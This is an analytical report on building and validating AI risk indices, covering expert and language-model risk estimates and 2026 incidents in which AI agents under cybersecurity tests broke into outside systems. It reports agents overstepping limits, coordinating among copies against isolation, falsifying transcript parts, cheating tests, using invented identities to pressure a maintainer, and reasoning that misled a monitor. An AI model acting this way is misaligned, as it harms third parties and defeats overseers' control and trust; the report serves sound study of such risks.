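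In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated average loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than at baseline. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI already helps them research targets and write convincing emails. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

These estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Tests of safeguards could help estimate that chance, which would let the method distinguish between equally capable models with different safeguards.

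### How uncertainty multiplies

Three steps from the ransomware baseline show why the results are so uncertain. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team was 90% confident that the truth lay between them:

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code, after getting in | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights, after both | 25% | 70% | 90% |
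| Product of the column | 1.25% | 21% | 73% |

The high value of each step is about four times its low value, but the product of the high values is 58 times the product of the low ones.

A 58-fold range is right only if the three errors always go in the same direction. If they are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the combined range R is then roughly:

ln R = √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)²)

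Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each step's high value divided by its low value, which are 3.6, 4.5 and 3.6. This gives R ≈ 10.5, or about tenfold uncertainty. The true value of R is probably between 10 and 58, because a mistake about how well small companies defend themselves would affect all three steps.

Uncertainty about the number of attackers and the damage widens the range further. With the AI of October 2025, the language model's estimates for this scenario give a most likely total of about $103 million a year, with a 200-fold 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks, the most likely total is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The estimated effect of a large advance in AI is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty at either level.

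Murray and colleagues measure the effect of AI by comparing averages. The $102 million baseline is the product of single values, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

### Language models as experts

When the team gave the ransomware scenario to both groups, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk from AI were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

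The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, as the team acknowledges. But the comparison doesn't show which group was more accurate, because nobody has measured the true values.

The human answers had obvious problems too. One expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline risk without it, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also tested whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people who know they could be wrong might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts disagreed with the group but still gave narrow ranges.

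The language model's five personas agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because they are all the same model and probably share its errors. Murray and colleagues also report that the model's estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when they switched between Cybench and BountyBench, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

Some of its answers were inconsistent. In the table of factors above, the estimated chance of running malicious code falls slightly when AI becomes more capable, although a more capable AI should help at least as much as a less capable one.

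A more serious problem affects the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The model's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and this can lower an average by itself. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the method calculates the mean as:

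mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If a = 1, m = 2 and b = 15, the mean is 4. If the estimator lowers the maximum to 3, the mean falls to 2, although the most likely value hasn't changed. At least part of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from how the model represents uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but consider the estimates useful for showing directions and setting priorities. This assessment is too generous for these two scenarios, because even the direction is doubtful.

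### What nuclear and aviation engineers can check

SaferAI's method is based partly on probabilistic risk assessment, which was developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace the failures that would have to follow, and combine the probabilities of these events and failures. In a nuclear power station, for example, they estimate the chance of each sequence that could damage the reactor core.

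These industries set limits on failure rates far below what they could confirm by direct testing. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about three billion hours without such a failure. But engineers can test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which engineers can make more likely by giving the two systems separate power supplies and different designs.

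*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why developers can't simply copy this approach. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers with known or modelled failure rates, but no one can divide a neural network into parts like these. Fine-tuning or a new release can change how the network behaves. An AI system may also develop ways to fail that its designers never listed, which an electrical transformer can't do. A second copy of a model isn't an independent backup, because it has the same flaws.

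Developers can measure some links in the causal chain, such as how often an attack gets past a safeguard. They have much less evidence about how many people will attempt an attack and how much harm will follow.

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating probability and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the basic formula is:

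P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose that assessors place these three factors in the bands 10–100%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%. Multiplying them gives a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure such as 0.003%, but a regulator who accepts risks up to one in 100,000 would still not know whether to allow the system.

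The two methods also differ in how widely they search for risks. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could harm society. This can reveal unprecedented dangers, but Murray and colleagues warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own selection favours attacks that have happened before. They thought this reasonable for the following twelve months because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total, a forecast that can be checked against incidents.

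The method also has trouble with attacks that only become possible with AI. If no amateur currently attacks uranium-processing equipment, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The experts would have to estimate the new risk from scratch.

### The dispute over false precision

Advocates of numerical estimates argue that numbers expose assumptions that a word such as "significant" would hide. The ransomware model supports this. The team assumes that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average, but also cites a survey in which at least 56% paid. A reader who trusts the survey can substitute 56%, which raises the average ransom per successful attack from $165,000 to $308,000, and the total cost, including recovery, from $815,000 to $958,000. This changes the total by only about 18%, so researchers would do better to investigate the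 number of attackers or the chance of breaking in.

Scaling the baseline up to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This rough check suggests that the baseline is of the right order of magnitude, but it does not test the estimated effect of AI.

Critics object that writing a guess as a number doesn't make it a measurement. A figure such as $103 million looks precise even though much of it comes from one language model's judgement, and people may repeat it without its range. The range can also mislead, because it covers uncertainty about the factors in the model but not about factors the model leaves out. The experts estimated averages, so the range doesn't show how bad an exceptional year could be. Murray and colleagues say that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare disasters.

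Another argument for numerical estimates is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses didn't rise, that would be strong evidence against the model. But their published ransomware estimate is much harder to refute, because yearly losses of $20 million and $1 billion would both fall within its 90% range. Many victims also keep attacks secret, and losses normally vary a lot from year to year. One survey found that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year, and a later edition found that it had halved. A 50% increase due to AI would be very hard to detect in such data.

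The record of expert forecasts of AI progress gives each side some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks. Critics can fairly conclude that careful elicitation didn't prevent a large shared error, though advocates can reply that the error is visible only because the participants gave numbers.

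SaferAI's method partly avoids this error because it asks experts what would follow if AI reached a given ability, not when AI will reach it. The method uses benchmark results to estimate whether AI has that ability. Faster progress than expected would therefore raise the estimated risk without making the experts' answers wrong. But hardly anyone has tested how well experts can judge the step from a benchmark score to real damage, and forecasts of benchmark scores provide little evidence about this.

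Researchers could test such a model by registering their estimates in advance and scoring them as records of attacks accumulate. Bayesian pooling would then gradually give the records more weight than the experts' judgement. Until then, a regulator who uses the model should decide beforehand which value in the estimated range to compare with its limit. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the ransomware scenario would fall within it at the most likely value of $103 million but exceed it at the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion.

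## Incidents in deployment and testing: checking indices against events

Recorded incidents could provide the outcome data that benchmarks and expert models lack. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations or people during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anyone can compare these events with earlier ratings of the developers' models, but the comparison properly tests an index only if the record is fairly complete and includes uses that ended safely. At present, incidents can reveal indicators missing from an index, but they can't show whether the index's probabilities are right.

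### What incident databases record

The MIT AI Risk Initiative catalogues and classifies incidents in which AI has already caused harm. It works with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its monitor collects reports of both from international news. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the OECD acknowledges that public reporting captures only part of what occurs.

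Incident collections are useful for finding kinds of harm that are missing from an index, because one well-documented case is enough to reveal a gap. They are much less useful for validating an index, because they record incidents selectively, have no common scale of severity, and don't count the uses in which nothing went wrong.

The number of incidents on record depends heavily on whether developers look for them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. None of the four was in the public record in June. An incident database can therefore make a company that searches its transcripts look more dangerous than one that doesn't, because the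 second company has no incidents to report.

Some incidents are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. The monitors would have flagged every incident in the test except the one that worried the company most, in which the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. If many developers relied on monitors like these, incident databases would contain too few cases in which a model misjudged its situation.

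Judgements of severity can change even when the facts don't. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Someone grading the incidents for a database might therefore have rated them as less serious in July than in September.

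Whether an event counts as an incident also depends on the definition used. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent's failed attack on a stranger's software would probably be a control incident under this definition, but only a hazard under the OECD's.

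The missing count of uses is the most serious of these faults. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one for every 23,500 transcripts in its first search. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The four incidents together involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. Both rates are correct and the models' behaviour was the same, but the second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because its denominator is much larger. The wider search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It also included logs from subagents, so a single run could produce several transcripts.

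### Hundreds of agents, few independent events

The largest of the 2026 incidents shows that a prominent fraction can mislead. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

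That is 58% of the 1,200 agents that communicated, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If the total was 30,000, about 2.3% took part. The 1,200 were also not typical, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task impossible to solve as intended.

The 700 agents don't provide 700 independent observations either. They shared information and gave one another assignments, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. For validating an index, the attack is closer to one event than to 700. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the record isn't fully reliable.

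Anthropic's seven runs have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Four were runs of the same test, and in all four Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. One outside partner built all the tests, and a misconfiguration in each gave the model internet access although the instructions said it had none. An index that scores only the model has no indicator for such a fault.

### The 122 runs at AISI

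AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so readers can calculate an incident rate. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

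The observed rate is 10 / 122 = 8.2%. A common 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. The result is 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs are independent. The same formula gives very different results for the individual models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
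|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would probably have been about one run in five.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to one agent's single sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as about 30 independent runs, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 2.6% to 23%.

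Even a precise rate from these runs would not apply to deployed systems. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It chose a hard hacking task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules. Ordinary users rarely set such tasks, and the models were not commercially available in the configurations AISI tested.

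Safeguards would probably have reduced the rate a great deal. Anthropic examined its three main incidents and found that the classifiers it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, and that a separate filter in its coding product would have blocked two. Because these checks used known incidents, they don't show how often the same safeguards would stop an unfamiliar one.

### Replaying an incident

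Researchers can get more data from a rare event by restarting a model from a point in the transcript and seeing what it does. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic did this with the AISI incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

The 83% rate in replays is consistent with the 21% in AISI's runs, because each replay starts in a situation that many runs may never reach. If a quarter of runs reached a similar point and 83% of those led to an attack, the overall rate would be about 21%. Replays are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often harm will occur. They are good evidence that the behaviour was not a fluke and that other models tend to behave differently in the same situation.

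AISI and Anthropic have also built new tests from past incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulation, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's recreation of its own most worrying incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

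The newest model behaved worst in the OpenAI results, which alone would have suggested that the risk rises with each release. In the other set of tests, newer models behaved better. Together, the results are evidence against using a model's release date, or general progress in capability, as a stand-in for this kind of risk.

Evaluation awareness is the main weakness of these tests. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Tests built from past incidents also can't measure failures nobody has seen yet, and AISI considers finding such failures an urgent and unsolved problem.

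### What earlier ratings had found

Concordia AI's 2025 report gave the GPT and Claude families a low Risk Index in every domain. Within a year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outsiders. These events are a poor test of whether the index was accurate.

The report could not have covered the models in these incidents. The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the others involved later models. An index could have been accurate for the models it scored and still become outdated within months.

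The tasks also differed. Many safety benchmarks of the kind Concordia AI used reward a model for refusing a dangerous request. In the 2026 tests, the evaluators wanted the models to hack something rather than refuse, and agents failed by attacking targets outside the exercise.

The conditions also made harm more likely. The developers' usual safeguards were off or reduced, and the agents had more opportunity to do damage than a model answering benchmark questions. Anthropic's seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and OpenAI's test involved tens of thousands of agents. Even a low risk per hour can lead to an incident over enough hours.

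A low Risk Index is a comparison with other models, not a probability. Refuting it would require showing that GPT and Claude models behave worse than their rivals under the same conditions. This can't be established from the public record, because OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own failures in unusual detail. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

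Ratings of the models involved are a better comparison, but few exist. According to OpenAI, the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that it used only internally, so no public index could have rated it. An index that covers only released models leaves out systems that may be running in large numbers, with fewer safeguards, inside the company that built them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, did have a public record. In June, METR found that it cheated unusually often, which was a relevant warning because the Hugging Face attack grew out of attempts to cheat a test. But the finding was not a forecast of attacks on outsiders, and in AISI's testing, Sol took unsanctioned action in only one of 35 runs.

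FAR.AI's security leaderboard gives the opposite impression of Sol, which withstood every attempt to break its safeguards. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI measured whether an attacker could make the model misbehave, while nobody had instructed the agents in the July incidents to attack outsiders. A high score for resisting misuse therefore gives little reassurance about what an agent will do on its own initiative.

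For Mythos 5, the capability evidence was a better guide than the safety evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had described an earlier model in the line as a step up over previous frontier models. This correctly indicated that such a model could do serious damage, but not that it would do so without being told to. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same recklessness in previous models, including a search for user credentials by Mythos Preview. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

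The reason is that Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. The agents at OpenAI and AISI also faced tasks that were impossible or that they believed were impossible. How a model behaves when it can't succeed within the rules is therefore a strong candidate for a missing indicator. The incidents also suggest other indicators, such as whether agents coordinate with copies of themselves and whether the operator has isolated and monitored the environment. AISI (2026) treats both the model's failure to respect its limits and the security of the test environment as problems to fix.

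All such comparisons risk hindsight bias. Suppose ten indices each independently had an even chance of ranking two models in the order that later events suggested. The chance that at least one got the order right would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. With so many ratings and so few incidents, someone can nearly always find a rating that seems to have predicted events and another that seems to have got them badly wrong.

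### What a fair test would need

The makers of an index can guard against hindsight by publishing their predictions before a test or release. Each prediction would specify the model version, its safeguards and access, the period covered, the outcome and its probability. Without these details, the makers could later say that an incident fell outside the conditions they had in mind.

AISI's runs show how much such a record could achieve. Suppose one index had predicted unsanctioned action in 2% of those runs and another had predicted 10%. They would have expected 2.4 and 12.2 runs with such action, and AISI found 10. The ratio of the probabilities that the two predictions assign to this result is:

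(0.10 / 0.02)¹⁰ × (0.90 / 0.98)¹¹² ≈ 700

If the runs were independent, the result would favour the second index by about 700 to 1. If they contained only a quarter as much information, the ratio would be the fourth root of 700, or about 5 to 1, which would still be useful evidence but far from decisive. Evaluators who want to validate an index should therefore prevent agents in different runs from affecting one another, which would also make the tests safer.

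Testing whether an index ranks models correctly takes more than AISI's seven models, only two of which took unsanctioned action. A perfect index would rate those two as riskier than the other five, but a random ranking would do so one time in 21. The other five models also averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of not misbehaving in nine.

The parties would then need a common definition of the outcome. The US definition of a control incident is a reasonable start but covers only part of what an index might predict. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, since an adversary directed it. An index of agents' vulnerability to hijacking would therefore need a different outcome. The word "significant" is also open to judgement, so two companies could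 classify the same event differently. Independent reviewers could grade a sample of cases from every company to measure the disagreement.

A good incident record would separate what happened from theories about why. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond that assignment, the evidence, how people detected and contained the action, and its effects on others. An agent's own explanation is not enough. Anthropic revised its account of what the models believed during its July incidents, but its records of what they did remained valid.

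Usage counts are harder to obtain, because they can reveal commercially sensitive information. But developers could report the number of agent runs and hours without sharing the contents of transcripts, grouped broadly by factors such as whether the agent had internet access, which safeguards were on, and whether the use was internal or public. Hours matter because an agent has many more opportunities to cause an incident in a 34-hour run than in a one-minute run. Developers would also have to report how thoroughly they searched for incidents. AISI's general security monitoring happened to flag unusual traffic, and AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

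Near-miss reports would add data before serious harm occurs. The US guidance defines a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that used shared infrastructure to communicate in May 2026 and compromised it in early July, before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Someone might have asked about these events if they had been listed in an outside register.

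Near-misses are also more common than incidents, which makes their rate easier to estimate. If events are independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly 60% of the count for 10 incidents and about 14% for 200 near-misses. An index validated on near-misses would predict incidents well only if the ratio of near-misses to incidents stayed roughly the same. That ratio could easily change, since a more capable agent may succeed where an earlier one failed, and better containment may stop an agent that would once have escaped.

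Companies have little incentive to supply these data. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies' guidance asks companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to US agencies. A company that reports everything may look worse than one that reports nothing, and detailed record-keeping costs small developers proportionately more. Common templates and shared test facilities would lower the cost. Confidential reporting, with public totals for the whole industry, would reduce the damage to a company's reputation from reporting fully, but outsiders could not use those totals to check an index that ranks individual companies or models.

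## What a bespoke index for advanced AI would need to include

An organisation can build an index before good incident records exist, provided that the index makes predictions that could be tested against later records. Such an index might cover, for example, a hypothetical agent that pays a retail chain's suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the chain's orders and sends the money.

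### Outcome, period and unit

The outcome has to be something that two people would count in the same way. "Financial harm" is too vague, but an auditor can check the accounts for "a payment of more than €1,000 that the retailer did not owe". The index also needs a period, such as one month, and a unit. Here the unit is the agent as deployed for this retailer, meaning a particular version of the model with its instructions, tools, payment limits and safeguards.

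In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risk without stating how people will use it. Scoring only the model would be cheaper, since its developer could do it once for thousands of customers, but the score would leave out that information. Khlaaf proposes defining an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. The payment agent's domain might be invoices in English or German, for up to €50,000, from suppliers already on the retailer's list, and its score would apply only to those invoices.

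A system's boundaries can be hard to define. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that there is no standard way to record which components a system takes from other companies and who is responsible for each. The payment agent might combine one company's model with another's email filter and rely on the bank to detect fraud. The index should list all three, but count the bank's check as a safeguard only if the bank has agreed to keep it running.

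### The seven components

Capability is what the agent can do when it tries, which limits the damage it could cause. Testers should find out whether it can add a new payee, find passwords in old emails, or split a large payment to stay under a limit. They will underestimate its capability if they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than it could have in use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of its voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, therefore requires developers to test a model with tools like those it will have in use and to match the skill of the people who might misuse it.

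Propensity is how often the agent takes a harmful action when it has the opportunity. The tests should include tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules, since agents faced such tasks in several of the 2026 incidents. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, the index should multiply the test rate by how often the opportunity arises. If the agent pays 1% of the false invoices in a test, and 1% of real invoices are false, it will make a wrong payment in 1 of 10,000 tasks. Reporting the test rate as the rate per task would overstate the risk a hundredfold. Tests can also understate the risk if the agent recognizes that it is being evaluated and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

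The index needs to include the share of harmful actions that safeguards stop, including when someone is trying to get around them. Tests on familiar attacks can overstate this share. Ziosi and colleagues cite "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous abilities from a model. It suppresses them in most situations, but attackers can easily bring them back. Safeguards can also be counted twice. If testers measured propensity with the safeguards switched on, the result already includes their effect, and subtracting it again would make the agent look too safe.

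Exposure covers the number of tasks, the people who can send the agent invoices and the accounts it can reach. The number of tasks alone can mislead, because 100 payments to new suppliers may carry more risk than 10,000 to familiar ones. The retailer can get these figures from its own logs, but outsiders usually can't. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers publish little data on how people use their models.

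Severity is the size of the loss, and reversibility is how much of it the retailer can recover. If the average wrong payment is €20,000 and the bank recovers three quarters of the money, the average net loss is €5,000. The index should also give the loss in the worst 1% of cases, because a rare payment of several million euros may not be apparent from the average. Some harms can't be reversed at all, such as the theft of personal data that criminals have already copied.

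Detectability covers the share of harmful events that someone notices and how quickly they notice them. A flaw that goes unnoticed for a month can cause losses all month. The index also has to correct for missed events. If auditors find half of the wrong payments, one recorded case a month means two real ones. The retailer could measure this share by planting 100 false records in its accounts and counting how many the auditors find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the auditors probably find a smaller share of the real errors.

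The last component is the quality of the evidence. Suppose testers saw three harmful actions in 30,000 tasks, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. Weak evidence should widen the range around a score rather than add points to it, because otherwise a poorly tested safe agent could get the same score as a thoroughly tested dangerous one.

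A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for unrealistic or faulty tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did. The European Commission's code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most responses, but they would miss a fault that affects 5% of responses 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to find rare faults.

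### Why exposure belongs in the index

Call the payment agent System X, and compare it with System Y, a more careful agent that works for a much larger chain. The expected number of harmful events is:

events per month = tasks per month × harmful actions per task × share that safeguards miss

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful actions per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
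| Harmful actions per month | 10 | 50 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful events per month | 1 | 5 |

An index without exposure would rate Y as half as risky as X, although Y causes five times as many harmful events.

One could object that this penalises a good product for being popular. If Y took over X's work, the expected number of events from that work would fall from 1 to 0.5 a month. A buyer choosing an agent for a fixed amount of work should therefore compare rates per task. The index should publish those rates and also the monthly total, because insurers, and regulators deciding where to send inspectors, need the total.

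The total also has to cover every deployment of the same system. Otherwise Y's developer could split Y's work into ten deployments of 100,000 tasks each. Each deployment would have an expected 0.5 events a month and look safer than X, even though the expected total would still be five.

### When safeguards fail together

The safeguards that stop 90% of wrong payments might consist of two layers. Suppose a filter stops 80% of wrong payments and a human reviewer catches half of the rest, so 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get through. This assumes the reviewer is as good at catching the payments that fooled the filter as at catching wrong payments in general. If well-forged invoices fool both, the reviewer may add nothing. Then 20% of wrong payments would get through, and X would have two events a month and Y ten. Evaluators should test the layers together instead of multiplying separate results.

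Copies of an agent can also fail together, because they share the same flaws. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts fail at random, as when radiation damages a component, while software failures are systematic and have a cause in the design. Suppose Y's safeguards stop everything in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth month a faulty update stops them from working at all. They still stop 90% of harmful actions on average, but the pattern of events is very different:

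| System Y | Safeguards fail independently | Safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average events per month | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one event in a month | 99% | 10% |
| Chance of more than ten events in a month | 1.4% | 10% |
| Average events in a month when the safeguards are down | – | 50 |

Suppose one arrangement leads to five losses in each of ten months, and a second leads to 50 losses in one of those months and none in the others. An index that reported only the chance of at least one loss in a given month would rate the second as much safer, while one that reported only the average would rate them the same. The average is enough if 50 losses in one month are no worse than five in each of ten months. It isn't enough if 50 losses at once would bankrupt the company, or if the harm can't be undone.

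An attacker could do much more damage than either column shows. Suppose someone finds wording that always fools both the agent and its safeguards, and puts it into 1% of the invoices Y receives in a month. Y would make 10,000 wrong payments instead of five.

The payment agent's failure rate across a random sample of invoices is a meaningful average. Khlaaf therefore goes too far, for this agent, in arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. But the rate holds only while the mix of invoices stays the same, and an attacker can change the mix. The index should therefore also estimate the loss in a bad month, assuming that one trick defeats the agent and every safeguard that relies on recognising it. A daily cap on payments would still limit this loss, because it works even if nobody recognises the trick.

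### One number or a profile

A single number is useful to a manager who has 200 agents and time to inspect ten. One argument against a profile of several scores is that readers will combine them anyway, with unstated weights, and that sellers will advertise whichever score looks best. But a single number can suggest false precision, and Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards don't require one.

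The payment agent's index can measure wrong payments in euros, but a leaked medical record has no agreed price. A profile with one line for each kind of harm, in its own unit and with a range, is therefore better than a single score. A manager who needs a ranking can still calculate one using weights the organisation has published.

### Averaging or limits

Risk managers sometimes accept a risk because they have achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent". This makes sense along a single route to harm, because strong safeguards reduce the damage from an agent that often misbehaves. It makes much less sense between different harms, because an agent making fewer wrong payments doesn't help the people whose data it has leaked. An index should therefore let its components offset each other when estimating one kind of harm, but set a separate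 limit for each grave harm.

The main argument against limits is that measurement errors cause false alarms. If a safe system had a 5% chance of appearing to exceed each of 20 limits, and the errors were independent, it would appear to exceed at least one 64% of the time. This is a good reason to set few limits, but not to let good results elsewhere offset a grave danger.

The European Commission's code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty. One way to add a margin is to apply the limit to the top of the estimated range. X is expected to cause one event a month, but the range runs from 0.2 to 2.9. Under a limit of two events a month, X would pass on the best estimate but fail on the upper one. Its operator could narrow the range by running more tests, so this rule would reward better evidence as well as a lower event rate.

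### Public or secret tests

Public tests let critics find faulty questions and let small developers check their systems before paying for a score. Secret tests, such as Gray Swan's, are harder to train on but harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and all retired questions, but keep current questions secret and have a second evaluator inspect them.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when the system runs on its developer's computers, because the developer could record them. The code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without permission. Ziosi and colleagues call the wider problem "mutual privacy", since the developer also wants to hide its designs from the evaluator. They describe it as largely unexplored, although researchers have proposed encrypted tests and secure computing environments.

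### Developer or independent scoring

A developer knows its system best and can test it long before release, but it benefits from a good score. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily remove this conflict of interest. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding and a list of evaluators whom a regulator assigns in rotation. With rotation, however, each new evaluator has to learn how the system works, and few organisations have the necessary skills and computing power.

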